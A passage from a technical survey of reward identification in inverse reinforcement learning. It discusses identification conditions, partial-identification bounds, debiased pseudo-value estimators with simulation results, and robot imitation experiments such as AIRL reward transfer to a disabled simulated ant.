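A known ending can identify a reward that stays the same over time. Suppose the player makes a fixed number of presses and receives nothing afterwards. On the last press, the next room no longer matters, so the log-odds of "go right" are β. On the press before that, they are β + 0.9ρ. A player who likes the right room and a player who likes the button both press "go right" 71% of the time before the final press. On the final press, the first player's rate falls to 50%, while the second player's stays at 71%.

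Cao and colleagues give general conditions for this. In one case, actions have deterministic effects, the starting state can lead back to itself, and every state is within d steps of the start. If the reward doesn't change over time and the analyst knows any terminal reward, a horizon of d + 1 steps then identifies the reward up to a constant. For the two rooms, this means two presses. The analyst needs many separate games to estimate the choice probabilities at each step, and the player must know when the game will end.

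If the reward can change over time, the ambiguity returns. For example, the player may have loved pressing "go right" and lost interest just before the final press. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors*, select a reward that fits the demonstrations with the fewest changes. Their greedy algorithm works backwards from the end. It finds the longest final stretch that a single unchanging reward can explain, then repeats from the start of that stretch. They prove that it finds the smallest possible number of changes in polynomial time. For the player who chooses evenly on the last press, it finds a reward with no changes, which is a preference for the right room.

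Shehab and colleagues also consider rewards that combine a small number of unknown features with weights that vary over time. If the rewards at each step form the columns of a matrix, the number of features is the matrix's rank. Minimizing rank directly is difficult, so they minimize a convex substitute. Both methods use simplicity to choose among the rewards that fit the demonstrations, whereas a normalization sets a payoff to zero. If people's tastes change often, the simplest explanation can be wrong, and several equally simple rewards may fit.

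Assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features is a stronger restriction. Rolland and colleagues illustrate this with a model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies on its own. The model has 400 states, so the matrix for two environments would need a rank of 799 to identify an unrestricted reward up to a constant, but its rank is only 552. If the analyst knows that the reward is a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, the corresponding test succeeds and the weights are identified exactly. This result depends on the list of features being correct.

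### Bounds instead of a single answer

An analyst who cannot defend an exact restriction may still be confident of a weaker one. *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, 2020) calculates the range of answers consistent with the data and whatever restrictions the analyst finds credible. The bounds are sharp, meaning that only more data or assumptions could narrow them. If the target is a single number, such as the average welfare effect of a policy, the possible answers form an interval.

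In the two-room example, the record alone does not limit the value difference with swapped buttons, 9 − 18ρ. If the analyst assumes that the player dislikes neither the right room nor pressing "go right", ρ lies between 0 and 1, and the difference lies between −9 and 9. If the analyst also assumes that a press is worth at most 0.18 units, ρ is at least 0.8, and the interval narrows to −9 to −5.4. Always going left is then better under every remaining reward, although the analyst still does not know exactly what the player likes.

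The width of the interval also depends on the intervention. If "go right" fails 1% of the time instead, the difference is 9 − 0.09ρ. The first assumption alone then puts the difference between 8.91 and 9, which is more than enough to rank the policies, although it is too weak to do so when the buttons are swapped.

An analyst can find each end of the interval with linear programming when the two policies are fixed and the restrictions are linear like these, because policy values are linear in the reward. Predicting how people will adapt requires more general optimization. The bounds also have sampling error because the choice probabilities are estimated, and Kalouptsidi and colleagues account for it by repeating the calculation on subsamples of the data. They apply the method to a simulated model of firms entering and leaving a market and to the export decisions of Colombian manufacturing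 plants, adding restrictions one at a time to show how much each narrows the interval.

*Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, 2026), the newest version of this work, again derives bounds, which show which conclusions depend on which assumption. A reader who rejects the 0.18 limit on the value of a press can return to the wider range of −9 to 9, which does not determine the ranking.

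## Simulation studies of the estimators

The results so far assume that the behaviour policy π0 and the transition law P are known. An analyst with a finite record has to estimate both, and any error in π0 carries over into the pseudo-reward. Simulations can measure the effect of these errors because the researchers specify the demonstrator and the environment, so they can calculate the right answer.

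### Estimating a pseudo-value in steps

The simplest approach is to train a classifier to predict the demonstrator's actions, take the log of its probabilities, and calculate what the target policy would earn. Statisticians call this a *plug-in* estimate. It is usually biased, because flexible classifiers and regressions smooth their predictions, and the smoothing errors need not average out along a policy's path. Van der Laan and colleagues construct a *debiased* estimator, which adds two corrections:

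1. Fit a classifier π̂0 that predicts the action from the state, and set r̂0 = log π̂0.
2. Fit the Q-function Q̂ of the target policy π, with r̂0 as the reward. The repeated regressions from Section 4 will do this, with π as the reference policy. Average Q̂ over the actions of π to get V̂, and average V̂ over the recorded starting states to get the plug-in estimate.
3. Estimate a weight w(s) for each state: the expected discounted number of visits by π, divided by how common the state is in the data.
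4. Add the average over recorded moves of w(s) × π(a|s)/π̂0(a|s) × [r̂0(s,a) + γV̂(s') − Q̂(s,a)].
5. Add the average over recorded moves of w(s) × [π(a|s)/π̂0(a|s) − 1].

The analyst fits the classifier, the Q-function and the weights on four fifths of the data, calculates the corrections on the remaining fifth, and repeats this until each fifth has been held out once. Using the same data for both steps would give the corrections the same chance errors as the fits they are meant to check.

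Step 4 corrects errors in Q̂. In the two-room building, always going right has a pseudo-value of −3.41. Suppose the classifier is exact but the regressions give Q̂ = −3 for "go right" in both rooms. For each press of "go right", the bracket in step 4 is −0.341 + 0.9 × (−3) + 3 = −0.041. With γ = 0.9, the policy makes ten discounted steps, so the correction is 10 × (−0.041) = −0.41 and the estimate moves from −3 to −3.41.

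Step 5 corrects for errors in the classifier. Suppose π̂0 gives "go right" a probability of 0.75 instead of 0.711. Then r̂0 is log 0.75 = −0.288, and the plug-in estimate is −2.88. Step 4 makes no correction, because Q̂ is exactly consistent with the mistaken r̂0. Step 5 compares how often the player pressed "go right" with how often the classifier predicted it, and adds 10 × (0.711/0.75 − 1) = −0.52. The new estimate is −3.40, within about 0.01 of the true value.

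Ordinary *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates one policy's value from another policy's data, doesn't need step 5 because the data include the rewards. If the analyst's model of the reward is wrong, the recorded rewards differ from Q̂ and step 4 detects the difference. When the reward is the log of an estimated probability, the choices are the only evidence about it, so the estimator has to check the estimated reward against them.

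Step 5 uses the approximation log p ≈ log p̂ + (p/p̂ − 1), which leaves an error proportional to the square of the classifier's error. If either Q̂ or the weights are accurate, they can make up for errors in the other, but neither can correct for a classifier that stays wrong as the data grow.

The analyst estimates a value difference by subtracting one policy's estimated value from the other's. Subtracting trajectory by trajectory gives a standard error that accounts for the noise the two estimates share.

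The estimator needs another correction when the agent re-optimizes after losing an action, because the agent's new policy also depends on the estimated r0. Small errors in the predicted policy matter because a soft-optimal agent gives up some average reward for variety. They would have almost no effect on average reward if the agent maximized it exactly. This correction weights each state and action by how often the agent visits them and by the action's advantage.

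### How well the corrections work

Van der Laan and colleagues test the estimator in an environment with two continuous state variables and four actions. The state lies in a square, and each action pushes it in a different direction, with some random noise. The discount factor is 0.9. Each data set consists of n separate single-step transitions. The first target is the pseudo-value of a fixed policy that favours different actions in different parts of the square. The second is the pseudo-value of a soft-optimal agent with one action removed and a temperature of 0.6.

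Each row of the table summarizes results from 300 simulated data sets. The root-mean-square error combines bias and random variation, and coverage is the share of 95% confidence intervals that contain the true value.

| Target | n | Bias, plug-in | Bias, debiased | Root-mean-square error, plug-in | Root-mean-square error, debiased | Coverage, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy | 2,500 | 0.046 | 0.036 | 0.120 | 0.118 | 93.7% |
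| Fixed policy | 5,000 | 0.075 | 0.025 | 0.110 | 0.084 | 91.3% |
| Fixed policy | 10,000 | 0.082 | 0.014 | 0.095 | 0.051 | 97.0% |
| Re-optimizing agent | 2,500 | 0.115 | −0.028 | 0.130 | 0.072 | 90.0% |
| Re-optimizing agent | 5,000 | 0.083 | −0.013 | 0.093 | 0.047 | 91.3% |
| Re-optimizing agent | 10,000 | 0.064 | −0.009 | 0.070 | 0.030 | 94.3% |

For the fixed policy, the plug-in estimator's bias grows with the sample size. A likely reason is that the simulation fits Q̂ with quadratic functions of the state. If the true Q-function is not quadratic, more data only brings the fit closer to the best quadratic approximation. The debiased estimator uses the same quadratic functions, but its bias falls from 0.036 to 0.014.

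The corrections add almost no random variation. At n = 10,000, the standard deviation for the fixed policy is 0.049 with them and 0.048 without. The plug-in estimate's bias of 0.082 is 1.7 times its standard deviation, so a conventional 95% interval around the estimate would contain the true value only about 60% of the time, or about 40% for the re-optimizing agent.

With 300 data sets, an interval with true coverage of 95% would usually show coverage between 92.5% and 97.5%. Both results at n = 10,000 are in this range. The 90.0% coverage at n = 2,500 and both results at n = 5,000 are below it, so the intervals are somewhat too narrow in smaller samples.

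The test is favourable. The classifier has the same mathematical form as the true π0, so the simulation doesn't show what happens when the classifier cannot represent the demonstrator's behaviour. One action is fairly rare, making up about 5% of choices in the middle of the square, but the fixed policy also seldom takes it, and the re-optimizing agent no longer has it.

### Rare actions and rarely visited states

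The corrections divide by the estimated probability of the action, so a rare action makes them noisy. Suppose a target policy once takes an action that the demonstrator takes in 1 of 1,000 decisions, and the record contains 2,500 decisions from that state. We expect the action to appear two or three times. Each appearance adds 1,000/2,500 = 0.4 to the correction in step 5, which therefore has a standard error of 0.63. If the demonstrator took the action 5% of the time, the standard error would be 0.09. For a policy that takes the action at every step with γ = 0.9, both standard errors are ten times larger.

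The approximation behind step 5 also gets worse, since relative errors in small probabilities tend to be large. If the classifier estimates 0.001 when the truth is 0.002, r̂0 is 0.69 too low. The correction adds 1 on average, so the corrected value is 0.31 too high on average.

Rarely visited states cause a similar problem through the weights. Suppose the target policy spends half its time in states that make up 1% of the data. With γ = 0.9, it makes five discounted visits to these states, so records from them have an average weight of 5/0.01 = 500. In a data set of 2,500 moves, 25 records determine half the estimate. If the demonstrator took the target policy's action in only a tenth of those records, two or three records determine that half.

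Analysts often set a floor under the estimated probabilities. Van der Laan and colleagues use 0.001 for the fixed policy and 0.02 for the re-optimizing agent. A floor reduces the noise but can bias the estimates in favor of policies that take actions the demonstrator rarely took. For example, if an action has a true probability of 0.001, a floor of 0.02 raises its pseudo-reward from −6.9 to −3.9, so each use of the action makes a policy look 3 units better than it is.

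The theorems behind the confidence intervals exclude these cases. They assume that every action's probability stays above some fixed positive number in every state, and that the data cover all states. They also assume that any state can follow any other in a single step, with a probability density above some minimum. Few real environments meet the last condition. A taxi, for example, can't cross a city in one turn. The simulated environment meets it technically, but its noise almost never moves the state far across the square, and the estimator still worked. The condition on the demonstrator's actions is harder to do without, as the arithmetic above shows.

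### Recovering the reward itself

Other simulations measure how well an analyst can recover the reward after adding a normalization. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* compares GenPQR, its name for the procedure described in Section 4, with DeepPQR, which Sinong Geng and colleagues published in 2020. In these simulations, both methods assume that one "anchor" action has zero reward, and both start from an estimate of π0.

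DeepPQR and GenPQR differ in the data they use next. DeepPQR fits the value of taking the anchor action, using only the records in which the demonstrator took it, and then fits the reward with another regression. GenPQR fits a Q-function to the records of all actions and calculates the reward directly from it.

An anchor action that the demonstrator almost never takes is a problem in principle as well as in practice. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) derives an equation for the soft value in which minus the log of the anchor's probability acts as a reward, so the probability must not come arbitrarily close to zero. Bounded long-run values and a finite number of actions guarantee this, but the amount of data that DeepPQR can use still depends on how often the demonstrator took the anchor.

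The experiments use an environment from the DeepPQR paper, with five state variables, five actions and trajectories of ten steps. Both methods use the same estimate of π0. The errors are mean squared differences from the true reward, averaged over 100 runs.

| Demonstrations | Records of the anchor action | Error, DeepPQR | Error, GenPQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 trajectories, anchor 16% of actions | 311 | 2.60 | 0.91 |
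| 1,000 trajectories, anchor 16% of actions | 1,559 | 1.48 | 0.76 |
| 2,500 trajectories, anchor 25% of actions | 6,280 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

GenPQR's advantage over DeepPQR is large only when anchor records are scarce. The same pattern appears when the number of actions rises from 5 to 40 while the number of trajectories stays at 2,500. Anchor records fall from about 6,400 to 800, and DeepPQR's error rises above 4, while GenPQR's stays below 0.5. Even with 40 actions, the anchor accounts for about 3% of the records, so these tests don't cover a demonstrator who takes the anchor once in a thousand decisions.

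The choice of regression can matter as much as the choice of method. In a separate comparison with 1,000 trajectories, GenPQR's error was 0.37 with an ordinary classifier and neural networks, but 1.07 when boosted decision trees replaced the networks that fit the Q-function. DeepPQR's error was 0.79.

Another experiment tests Section 4's proposal to add a second data set that records outcomes but not actions. It uses 20 actions and 2,500 trajectories of behaviour. Without the second data set, and using the zero-reward anchor, DeepPQR's error is 2.253 and GenPQR's is 0.443, a difference due to the method. Adding 5,000 trajectories of outcomes lowers GenPQR's error to 0.210, but adding only 100 brings no measurable gain. If the researchers supply the true π0 and the true average outcomes, the error falls to 0.097, and the remaining error comes from the Q-function regressions alone.

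All these experiments measure error in the estimated reward, which is harder to estimate than a value difference. A reward estimate can differ from the true reward by a state potential and still give every value difference correctly, but the error measure counts the whole discrepancy. The log policy is the extreme case, with an error of 3.40 as an estimate of the reward, the worst of eight methods. In the two-room building, r0 gives every value difference exactly, but it has a mean squared error of 2.1 as an estimate of the reward that equals 1 in the right room.

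If GenPQR's later regressions were exact, its reward would give the same value differences as r̂0. So the experiments mostly test a stage that an analyst can skip when comparing policies in the original environment.

### How fast the errors shrink

The debiased estimator's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n under the conditions that van der Laan and colleagues assume, so four times as much data halves the error. The classifier's error can shrink more slowly, as long as it shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), because the correction leaves only the square of that error. For n = 10,000, n^(−1/4) is 0.1 and 1/√n is 0.01. Similarly, the errors in the weights and in Q̂ are multiplied together, so two errors of 10% leave one of about 1%.

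The simulation results are consistent with this rate. Between n = 2,500 and n = 10,000, the root-mean-square error of the debiased estimator falls by 57% for the fixed policy and 58% for the re-optimizing agent. These drops are slightly more than half because the bias is also disappearing. The plug-in estimator's error for the fixed policy falls by only 21%.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves a bound on GenPQR's reward error. Two parts of the bound, one for the classifier and one for the regressions, shrink as 1/√n. A third part depends on how well the chosen family of functions can represent the Q-function, and more data does not reduce it. The whole bound grows with 1/(1 − γ) and with a measure of how poorly the data cover the states and actions of the reference policy. An analyst recovering a reward can keep this measure small by choosing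 a reference policy close to the demonstrator's, but has less freedom when comparing policies, because the data must cover the policies being compared.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour make stronger assumptions: the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, the horizon is finite, and the analyst has access to the environment. The error in the weights then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of trajectories. This is the same rate as before, but it looks faster because they state it for the squared error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n. When actions have deterministic effects and the model is correct, the squared error is of order d/n, and no method can improve on this by more than constant and logarithmic factors, even if the analyst already knows the weights approximately.

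These guarantees do not require the demonstrator to visit every state, because the features let data from one state inform estimates at others. But their error measure gives little weight to directions of the reward that barely affect behaviour. One such direction is the split between liking the room and liking the button in the building where "go right" fails 1% of the time (Section 4). An estimate could meet the bound and still get that split badly wrong.

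When the environment is random, the standard tractable method may use the data less efficiently than maximum likelihood, but the maximum likelihood objective can have several local optima. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any method for random environments is both statistically optimal and practical to compute.

### A subsidy that the data cannot evaluate

Some errors do not shrink with more data. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show this by simulating a firm that decides each period whether to be active in a market with high, medium or low demand. The firm pays 9 to enter and a fixed cost of 5.5 each period it operates, and it receives a scrap value of 10 for its equipment if it leaves. The discount factor is 0.95. The analyst knows the firm's exact choice probabilities, the transition law and the profits before fixed costs, so there is no sampling error.

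The choices still don't identify the three costs separately, so researchers usually set either the scrap value or the fixed cost to zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues try both restrictions, and then predict the effects of two entry subsidies, one that pays 0.9 per entry and one that pays 10% of the entry cost. The true entry cost is 9, so the two subsidies are identical. The table shows the predictions for a firm outside the market when demand is low. The value gains are in soft value, which includes the shocks.

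| | True model | Scrap value set to zero | Fixed cost set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry cost | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Fixed cost | 5.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Scrap value | 10 | 0 | 120 |
| Probability of entry without a subsidy | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Probability of entry with a subsidy of 0.9 | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Probability of entry with a 10% subsidy | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |
| Gain in value from a subsidy of 0.9 | 5.54 | 5.54 | 5.54 |
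| Gain in value from a 10% subsidy | 5.54 | −0.30 | 89.76 |

The three models differ only by potential shaping. Setting the scrap value to zero adds a potential of −10 to the states in which the firm was active in the previous period, and setting the fixed cost to zero adds 110. The potential of −10 lowers the entry cost by 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, from 9 to −0.5, so the firm appears to receive money for entering. A 10% "subsidy" then takes away a tenth of that payment and reduces entry. When the fixed cost is set to zero, a 10% subsidy is worth 11.35 instead of 0.9. The model then predicts that firms will enter and leave repeatedly to collect it, and that an active firm facing medium demand will stay only 0.4% of the time, compared with the true 69.6%.

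A wrong restriction can also get the direction of an effect right but its size wrong. In another exercise, Kalouptsidi and colleagues give the firm the lower entry cost of a second market. The true saving is 3, but it is 1.1 in the model with no scrap value and 50.5 in the model with no fixed cost. When demand is low, the true probability of entry rises to 91.4%, while the first model predicts 81.7% and the second predicts almost 100%.

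Both restricted models correctly predict the effect of one change in the environment. If each level of demand becomes equally likely in every period, all three models predict that entry at low demand will rise to 87.0%. The restricted models are right here because demand affects only the profits, which the analyst already knows, and not the unknown costs. If the costs did vary with demand, this prediction could fail too.

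The largest plug-in bias in the simulations by van der Laan and colleagues was 0.082 units at n = 10,000. The false restriction on fixed costs produces an error of 84 units in the firm's gain from the 10% subsidy, even when the firm's choices are known perfectly.

### Choice models that are true by construction

All these simulations generate behaviour from the same choice model that the analyst assumes. The firm is soft-optimal, and so is the demonstrator in the GenPQR experiments, where the analyst uses the correct temperature. They can therefore reveal bias, noise and false normalizations, but not whether the model fits real people or machines.

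The test of the debiased estimator shows even less, because its only reward is the pseudo-reward. Van der Laan and colleagues specify the demonstrator's choice probabilities directly and treat the value under log π0 as the true value. The confidence intervals would cover that value just as well if the demonstrator chose out of habit or by rolling dice.

The pseudo-reward ranks the two cafés in the wrong order for the diner from Section 2. With records of 10,000 such diners, an analyst would estimate the advantage of café B, for someone who picks a dish there at random, at about −1.17 units (95% interval −1.22 to −1.13). The true advantage is 0.9 units, and more data would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

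A more demanding simulation would use a demonstrator with a known reward and a choice rule different from the one the estimator assumes, such as hyperbolic discounting or ignorance of some options, and compare the estimated value differences with the true ones. In the simulations described here, the analyst also has the correct discount factor and a complete description of the state, which real records do not include.

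## Robot and simulated-control experiments

Robotics researchers have often trained robots on rewards, such as the log of the demonstrator's policy, that are learned from demonstrations. Some demonstrators are agents trained with an entropy bonus, which should be close to soft-optimal, but others are people steering a robot arm by remote control, who may not be close to it.

The experiments in this section train a policy on the learned reward and then measure its true return or success rate. A direct test of the theorem in Section 2 would instead compute the value difference between two policies under log π0 and compare it with their difference in true reward, which is possible in any simulator with a known reward. Rawat and Rust attribute the choice of experiment to the fact that machine-learning researchers mostly infer rewards to train agents, while economists mostly want to evaluate policy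 changes. The retrained policy's score can show whether the learned reward ranks a good policy near the top, but it reveals little about the rest of the ranking and also depends on how well the training went.

### The log policy as a training reward

Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, use the log policy to improve a robot's imitation of its demonstrator. Their method has three steps:

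1. Fit a policy π̂0 to the demonstrations by *behavioural cloning*, which means learning to predict the action from the state.
2. Fix the reward α[log π̂0(a|s) − log p(a|s)], where p is uniform over the actions and α is a temperature.
3. Train the policy further in the same environment on this reward, with a temperature below α.

Because p is uniform, this reward equals α times the pseudo-reward plus a constant. Watson and colleagues show that it is a shaped version of the true reward. The robot trains under the same dynamics as the demonstrations, so the theorem in Section 2 applies. If the demonstrator fits the choice model, a policy that outperforms the demonstrator under this reward also outperforms it under the true reward.

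The temperature has to fall because the cloned policy is already soft-optimal at α, so training at that temperature would change nothing.

Further training also addresses a weakness of cloning, which is that a small error can take the robot into a state that no demonstration covers, where further errors follow. The theorem doesn't help there, because nobody knows π0 in those states. Watson and colleagues instead choose a network whose predictions become uniform far from the data. The reward is then zero for every action in unfamiliar states, positive for demonstrated actions in familiar states, and negative for other actions in familiar states, so the robot learns to return to familiar states. Returning is a reasonable guess about what the demonstrator would want, but the demonstrations do not identify it.

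Watson and colleagues first tried the method in two small environments with known dynamics. The table gives each policy's score.

| Environment | Demonstrator | Cloned policy | After training on the log-policy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four goals | 0.266 | 0.200 | 0.257 |
| Four goals, wind added | 0.123 | 0.086 | 0.107 |
| One goal | 1.237 | 1.237 | 1.237 |
| One goal, wind added | 0.052 | 0.002 | 0.044 |

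The policies were trained without wind and then tested in it, so the rows with wind measure how well a finished policy recovers from being blown off course. They don't test whether the reward would still rank policies correctly in the wind.

On simulated walking tasks, the method came close to the best alternatives. With a simulated robot hand that has 27 action dimensions, it matched or beat the cloned policy, while methods that train a reward and a policy against each other were unstable. It also learned to pick up, place and fit objects from up to 200 human demonstrations. On these tasks it needed fewer trials than an algorithm that had both the demonstrations and the true reward. Watson and colleagues attribute this to the cloned starting point and to the shaping, because the pseudo-reward credits a good move immediately, whereas the true reward may arrive only at the end of the task.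 So although mixing present and future reward makes r0 a poor description of what the demonstrator wants, it can also make r0 a good training signal.

The cloned policy limits the method. When the robot had to fit a part using camera images, cloning failed even with many demonstrations, and the further training failed too. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that they recover only a shaped reward. Recovering the true reward would require demonstrations from two environments or two discount factors, which are rarely available to someone teaching one robot one task.

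### Fine-tuning a large robot model

In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) apply an improved version of the method to pi-0.5, a large model that controls a robot arm from camera images. They leave the large model unchanged and clone a much smaller policy from the demonstrations. They compute the reward from the log of the smaller policy, and the arm executes the average of the two models' actions.

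The simulated experiments cover six tasks, with five runs of 500,000 steps for each. The table shows average success over all of training, calculated from the reported median shortfalls. The third column shows results for an algorithm that starts from the same cloned policy and data but receives a reward of −1 per step until it succeeds. The fourth shows results for ResFit, a competing method that learns corrections to the large model's actions.

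| Task | Large model alone | Log-policy reward | −1 per step | ResFit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 84% | 94% | 64% | 87% |
| Coffee | 78% | 95% | 38% | 97% |
| Mug Cleanup | 68% | 79% | 18% | 85% |
| Threading | 14% | 79% | 3% | 2% |
| Nut Assembly | 22% | 28% | 1% | 1% |
| Hammer Cleanup | 98% | 99% | 29% | 99% |

In Threading, which requires the arm to insert a part precisely, the success rate reached 92% by the end. The averages for the −1 reward are low partly because training on it initially destroys the skill the policy started with. Under the log-policy reward, the cloned policy already ranks near the top, so that reward gives no incentive to abandon it. Nut Assembly hardly improved. Ten times as many demonstrations helped the large model more on that task, raising its success rate to 54%, but the same increase lowered the success rate on Threading to 2%.

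Scherer and colleagues also tried cloning a policy that predicts corrections to the large model and taking the log of its action probabilities. This did worse on five of the six tasks. They suspect that such a policy describes the large model's errors rather than the demonstrator's behaviour. The theory supports this concern, since only the log of the demonstrator's own action probabilities is a shaped version of the demonstrator's reward.

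In a repeat of the experiment, a physical arm pushed a cube along a track with a rounded tool that the cube easily slips off. The arm became almost perfect within 50,000 steps, or about 28 minutes of practice. When the large model instead received 50,000 extra steps of human demonstration, it succeeded about half the time.

Neither paper reports a value difference between two given policies. The results support the narrower conclusion that, for these tasks, some policies the log-policy reward ranks above the cloned one are in fact better. They also show a limit that more practice will not remove. If the human operators hesitate, the reward favours hesitation, because it is higher for actions the demonstrator takes often.

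### Episodes that end early

In most manipulation tasks, the episode ends when the robot succeeds, and no reward follows, so the sign of the learned reward strongly affects the robot's behaviour. A reward that is never positive favours stopping early, even by failing, as Section 3 showed for r0. If every step earns a positive reward, the robot gains by never finishing.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with a three-state example in which the expert goes from a start state to a midpoint and then to a goal. It considers generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's moves from the learner's and rewards the learner for moves that look like the expert's. The common form of this reward is −log(1 − D), where D is the classifier's probability that a move came from the expert, so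 the reward is never negative.

Suppose the learner goes back from the midpoint to the start once before finishing. The first move makes up half of both records, so D is 1/2 and its reward is 0.69. The final move makes up half of the expert's record and a quarter of the learner's, so D is 2/3 and its reward is 1.10. The backward move never appears in the expert's record, so its reward is 0. With γ = 0.99, the direct route earns 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44, because the detour collects the first move's reward twice and is not penalized for going back.

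The log policy does not have this fault. If the expert had gone back from the midpoint one time in ten, r0 would be −2.30 for the backward move and −0.11 for the final one, so the direct route would have a much higher total reward. But the constant in Watson and colleagues' reward can cause a similar problem. Suppose a human operator is about to insert a part and has four possible actions. At each step, the operator waits with probability 0.6 and finishes with probability 0.3.

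| γ = 0.99 | Wait forever | Finish at once |
|---|---|---|
| Under log π0 | −51.1 | −1.2 |
| Under log π0 − log p | 87.5 | 0.2 |

Adding log 4 = 1.39 to the reward for every step reverses the ranking. We can't determine which version is right from the choices alone, because the two rest on different assumptions about the value of a step of choosing in itself. The plain log policy corresponds to a demonstrator who gets a bonus for random choice, whereas the ratio corresponds to one who gets no bonus for choosing uniformly and is penalized for any departure from uniform choice. The constant affects the ranking here only because the two policies stop at different times (Section 4).

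Watson and colleagues had this problem on the manipulation tasks, where their reward was mostly positive and discouraged the robot from finishing. They calculated an upper bound on the reward and subtracted it, which made the reward for every step negative. Kostrikov and colleagues instead learn a reward for the state after the episode ends. They mark that state with an extra input, so that the classifier can learn whether the expert tends to reach it. If the state's reward is r_end, an episode that stops also receives γr_end/(1 − γ), the value of staying there forever. The method therefore learns from the demonstrations whether ending is good or bad, so the researcher doesn't have to choose the reward's sign for each task.

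The sign of the reward also affects how much a success shows about what was learned from the demonstrations. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that a reward with the right sign can be enough to solve some tasks without any expert data. If a walking robot's episode ends when it falls, a positive reward at every step will teach it to stay up, whatever the classifier has learned. In the experiments by Scherer and colleagues, the simulator ends the episode when the robot succeeds, so a reward that is always negative carries information about the task that did not come from the demonstrations. They also tested an algorithm that receives −1 per step. It gets the same information and does much worse, which suggests that the learned reward contributes more than its sign. But that algorithm also lacks the penalty for departing from the cloned policy, so the learned reward may not explain the whole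 difference.

### A moved wall and a disabled ant

The best-known transfer experiments come from Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, published at a conference the following year. Their method, AIRL, also trains a classifier against a learner, but gives the classifier a special form:

D = exp(f)/(exp(f) + π(a|s)),

where π is the learner's policy and f is a function to be learned. Once the learner behaves exactly like the expert, the classifier can do no better than D = 1/2. Then exp(f) = π0(a|s), so f is log π0. If f can be any function of the state and action, AIRL arrives at the pseudo-reward by a longer route.

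Fu and colleagues restrict f to the form g(s) + γh(s') − h(s) to separate the reward from the potential. The function h accounts for the shaping, and they keep only g, which depends only on the state, as the reward. If the true reward also depends only on the state and actions have deterministic effects, g equals the true reward up to a constant, provided the environment meets the conditions in Section 4.

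The first experiment compared the state-only and state-action versions in random environments with 16 states and four actions. After the transition law changed, an agent retrained on the state-only reward was optimal, while one retrained on the state-action reward did little better than an agent acting at random. This is because, as Section 3 explains, a soft-optimal agent trained on log π0 repeats the demonstrator's action probabilities in any environment, and those probabilities are of little use once the actions have new effects.

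In the next test, a point moves through a small maze. It has to pass a wall on the left during the demonstrations and on the right afterwards. Only AIRL with a state-only reward got the point to the goal consistently. With the state-action reward, the point took the old route, which the wall now blocked. That route used to lead to states with a high soft value, and the log policy had included this value in its score for each move.

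The third test uses a simulated four-legged robot called an ant. The demonstrations came from a healthy ant running forwards, and Fu and colleagues then disabled and shrank its two front legs. An ant retrained on the state-only reward turned to face forwards and crawled with its hind legs, scoring 130. The healthy ant's policy, copied by GAIL, scored −59 on the disabled body, and retraining on the true reward scored 316. Retraining on the state-only reward therefore gave about half the improvement over copying that retraining on the true reward did. With the state-action reward, the ant did not move forwards.

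The state-only restriction supplied the missing information, and it was a good assumption because the tasks were about reaching a place or moving forwards. It would have been wrong for a demonstrator who cared about the movements themselves, like the player who enjoys pressing "go right". The restriction also lowered AIRL's score when there was no transfer. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, with the body unchanged, AIRL scored 1,839 with a state-action reward and 892 with a state-only one.

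Fu and colleagues also tested an older method, which fits its classifier to whole trajectories. Restricting its reward to the state did not help, and it scored −43 on the disabled ant. But it had already done badly on a healthy ant, scoring 461 against the expert's 1,538. A reward that doesn't reproduce the demonstrations in the environment where they were recorded fails for reasons unrelated to the potential, so its failure after transfer is not evidence about identification.

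### Later attempts with the ant

*f-IRL* (2020) presents a method that matches how often the expert visits each state, and reports a successful transfer to the disabled ant. For comparison, it quotes AIRL's published scores, because the researchers could not reproduce them using Fu and colleagues' code for the ant.

*Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a version of AIRL that reuses old trials to save time. The method copied the expert well on the training ant, but the altered ant could not relearn to walk from the learned reward. In the maze, the method reached the goal, but results varied greatly between runs. The paper suggests that the leg lengths in the original experiment may have made relearning easier.

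Transfer seems to depend on how the ant's body is changed. *oIRL* (2020) tests AIRL on an ant that learned to crawl sideways. The retrained ant averaged 134 over 100 runs with one leg shortened, but scored −12 with all four legs doubled in length. The first score may partly reflect how little the task changed, since a reward that still contains some potential-based shaping can transfer when the old movements have mostly the same effects as before.

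The training algorithm also matters. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats two algorithms as separate choices, one to train the learner while AIRL infers the reward and one to retrain the agent afterwards. It uses the standard algorithms PPO, which learns only from its current policy's trials, and SAC, which reuses old trials and explores more because of its entropy bonus. The tests cover several mazes, the disabled ant and an ant with legs twice as long.

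Retraining with SAC on rewards inferred with PPO gave results close to those of training on the true reward, even for the long-legged ant. Rewards inferred with SAC gave poor results whichever algorithm was used for retraining. AIRL can therefore infer a poor reward even under the same restriction and from the same kind of task. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes the success of PPO followed by SAC partly to the quality of the reward and partly to SAC's exploration in the new environment, since an ant that never tries crawling will score badly even on a perfect reward.

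### Demonstrations from several environments

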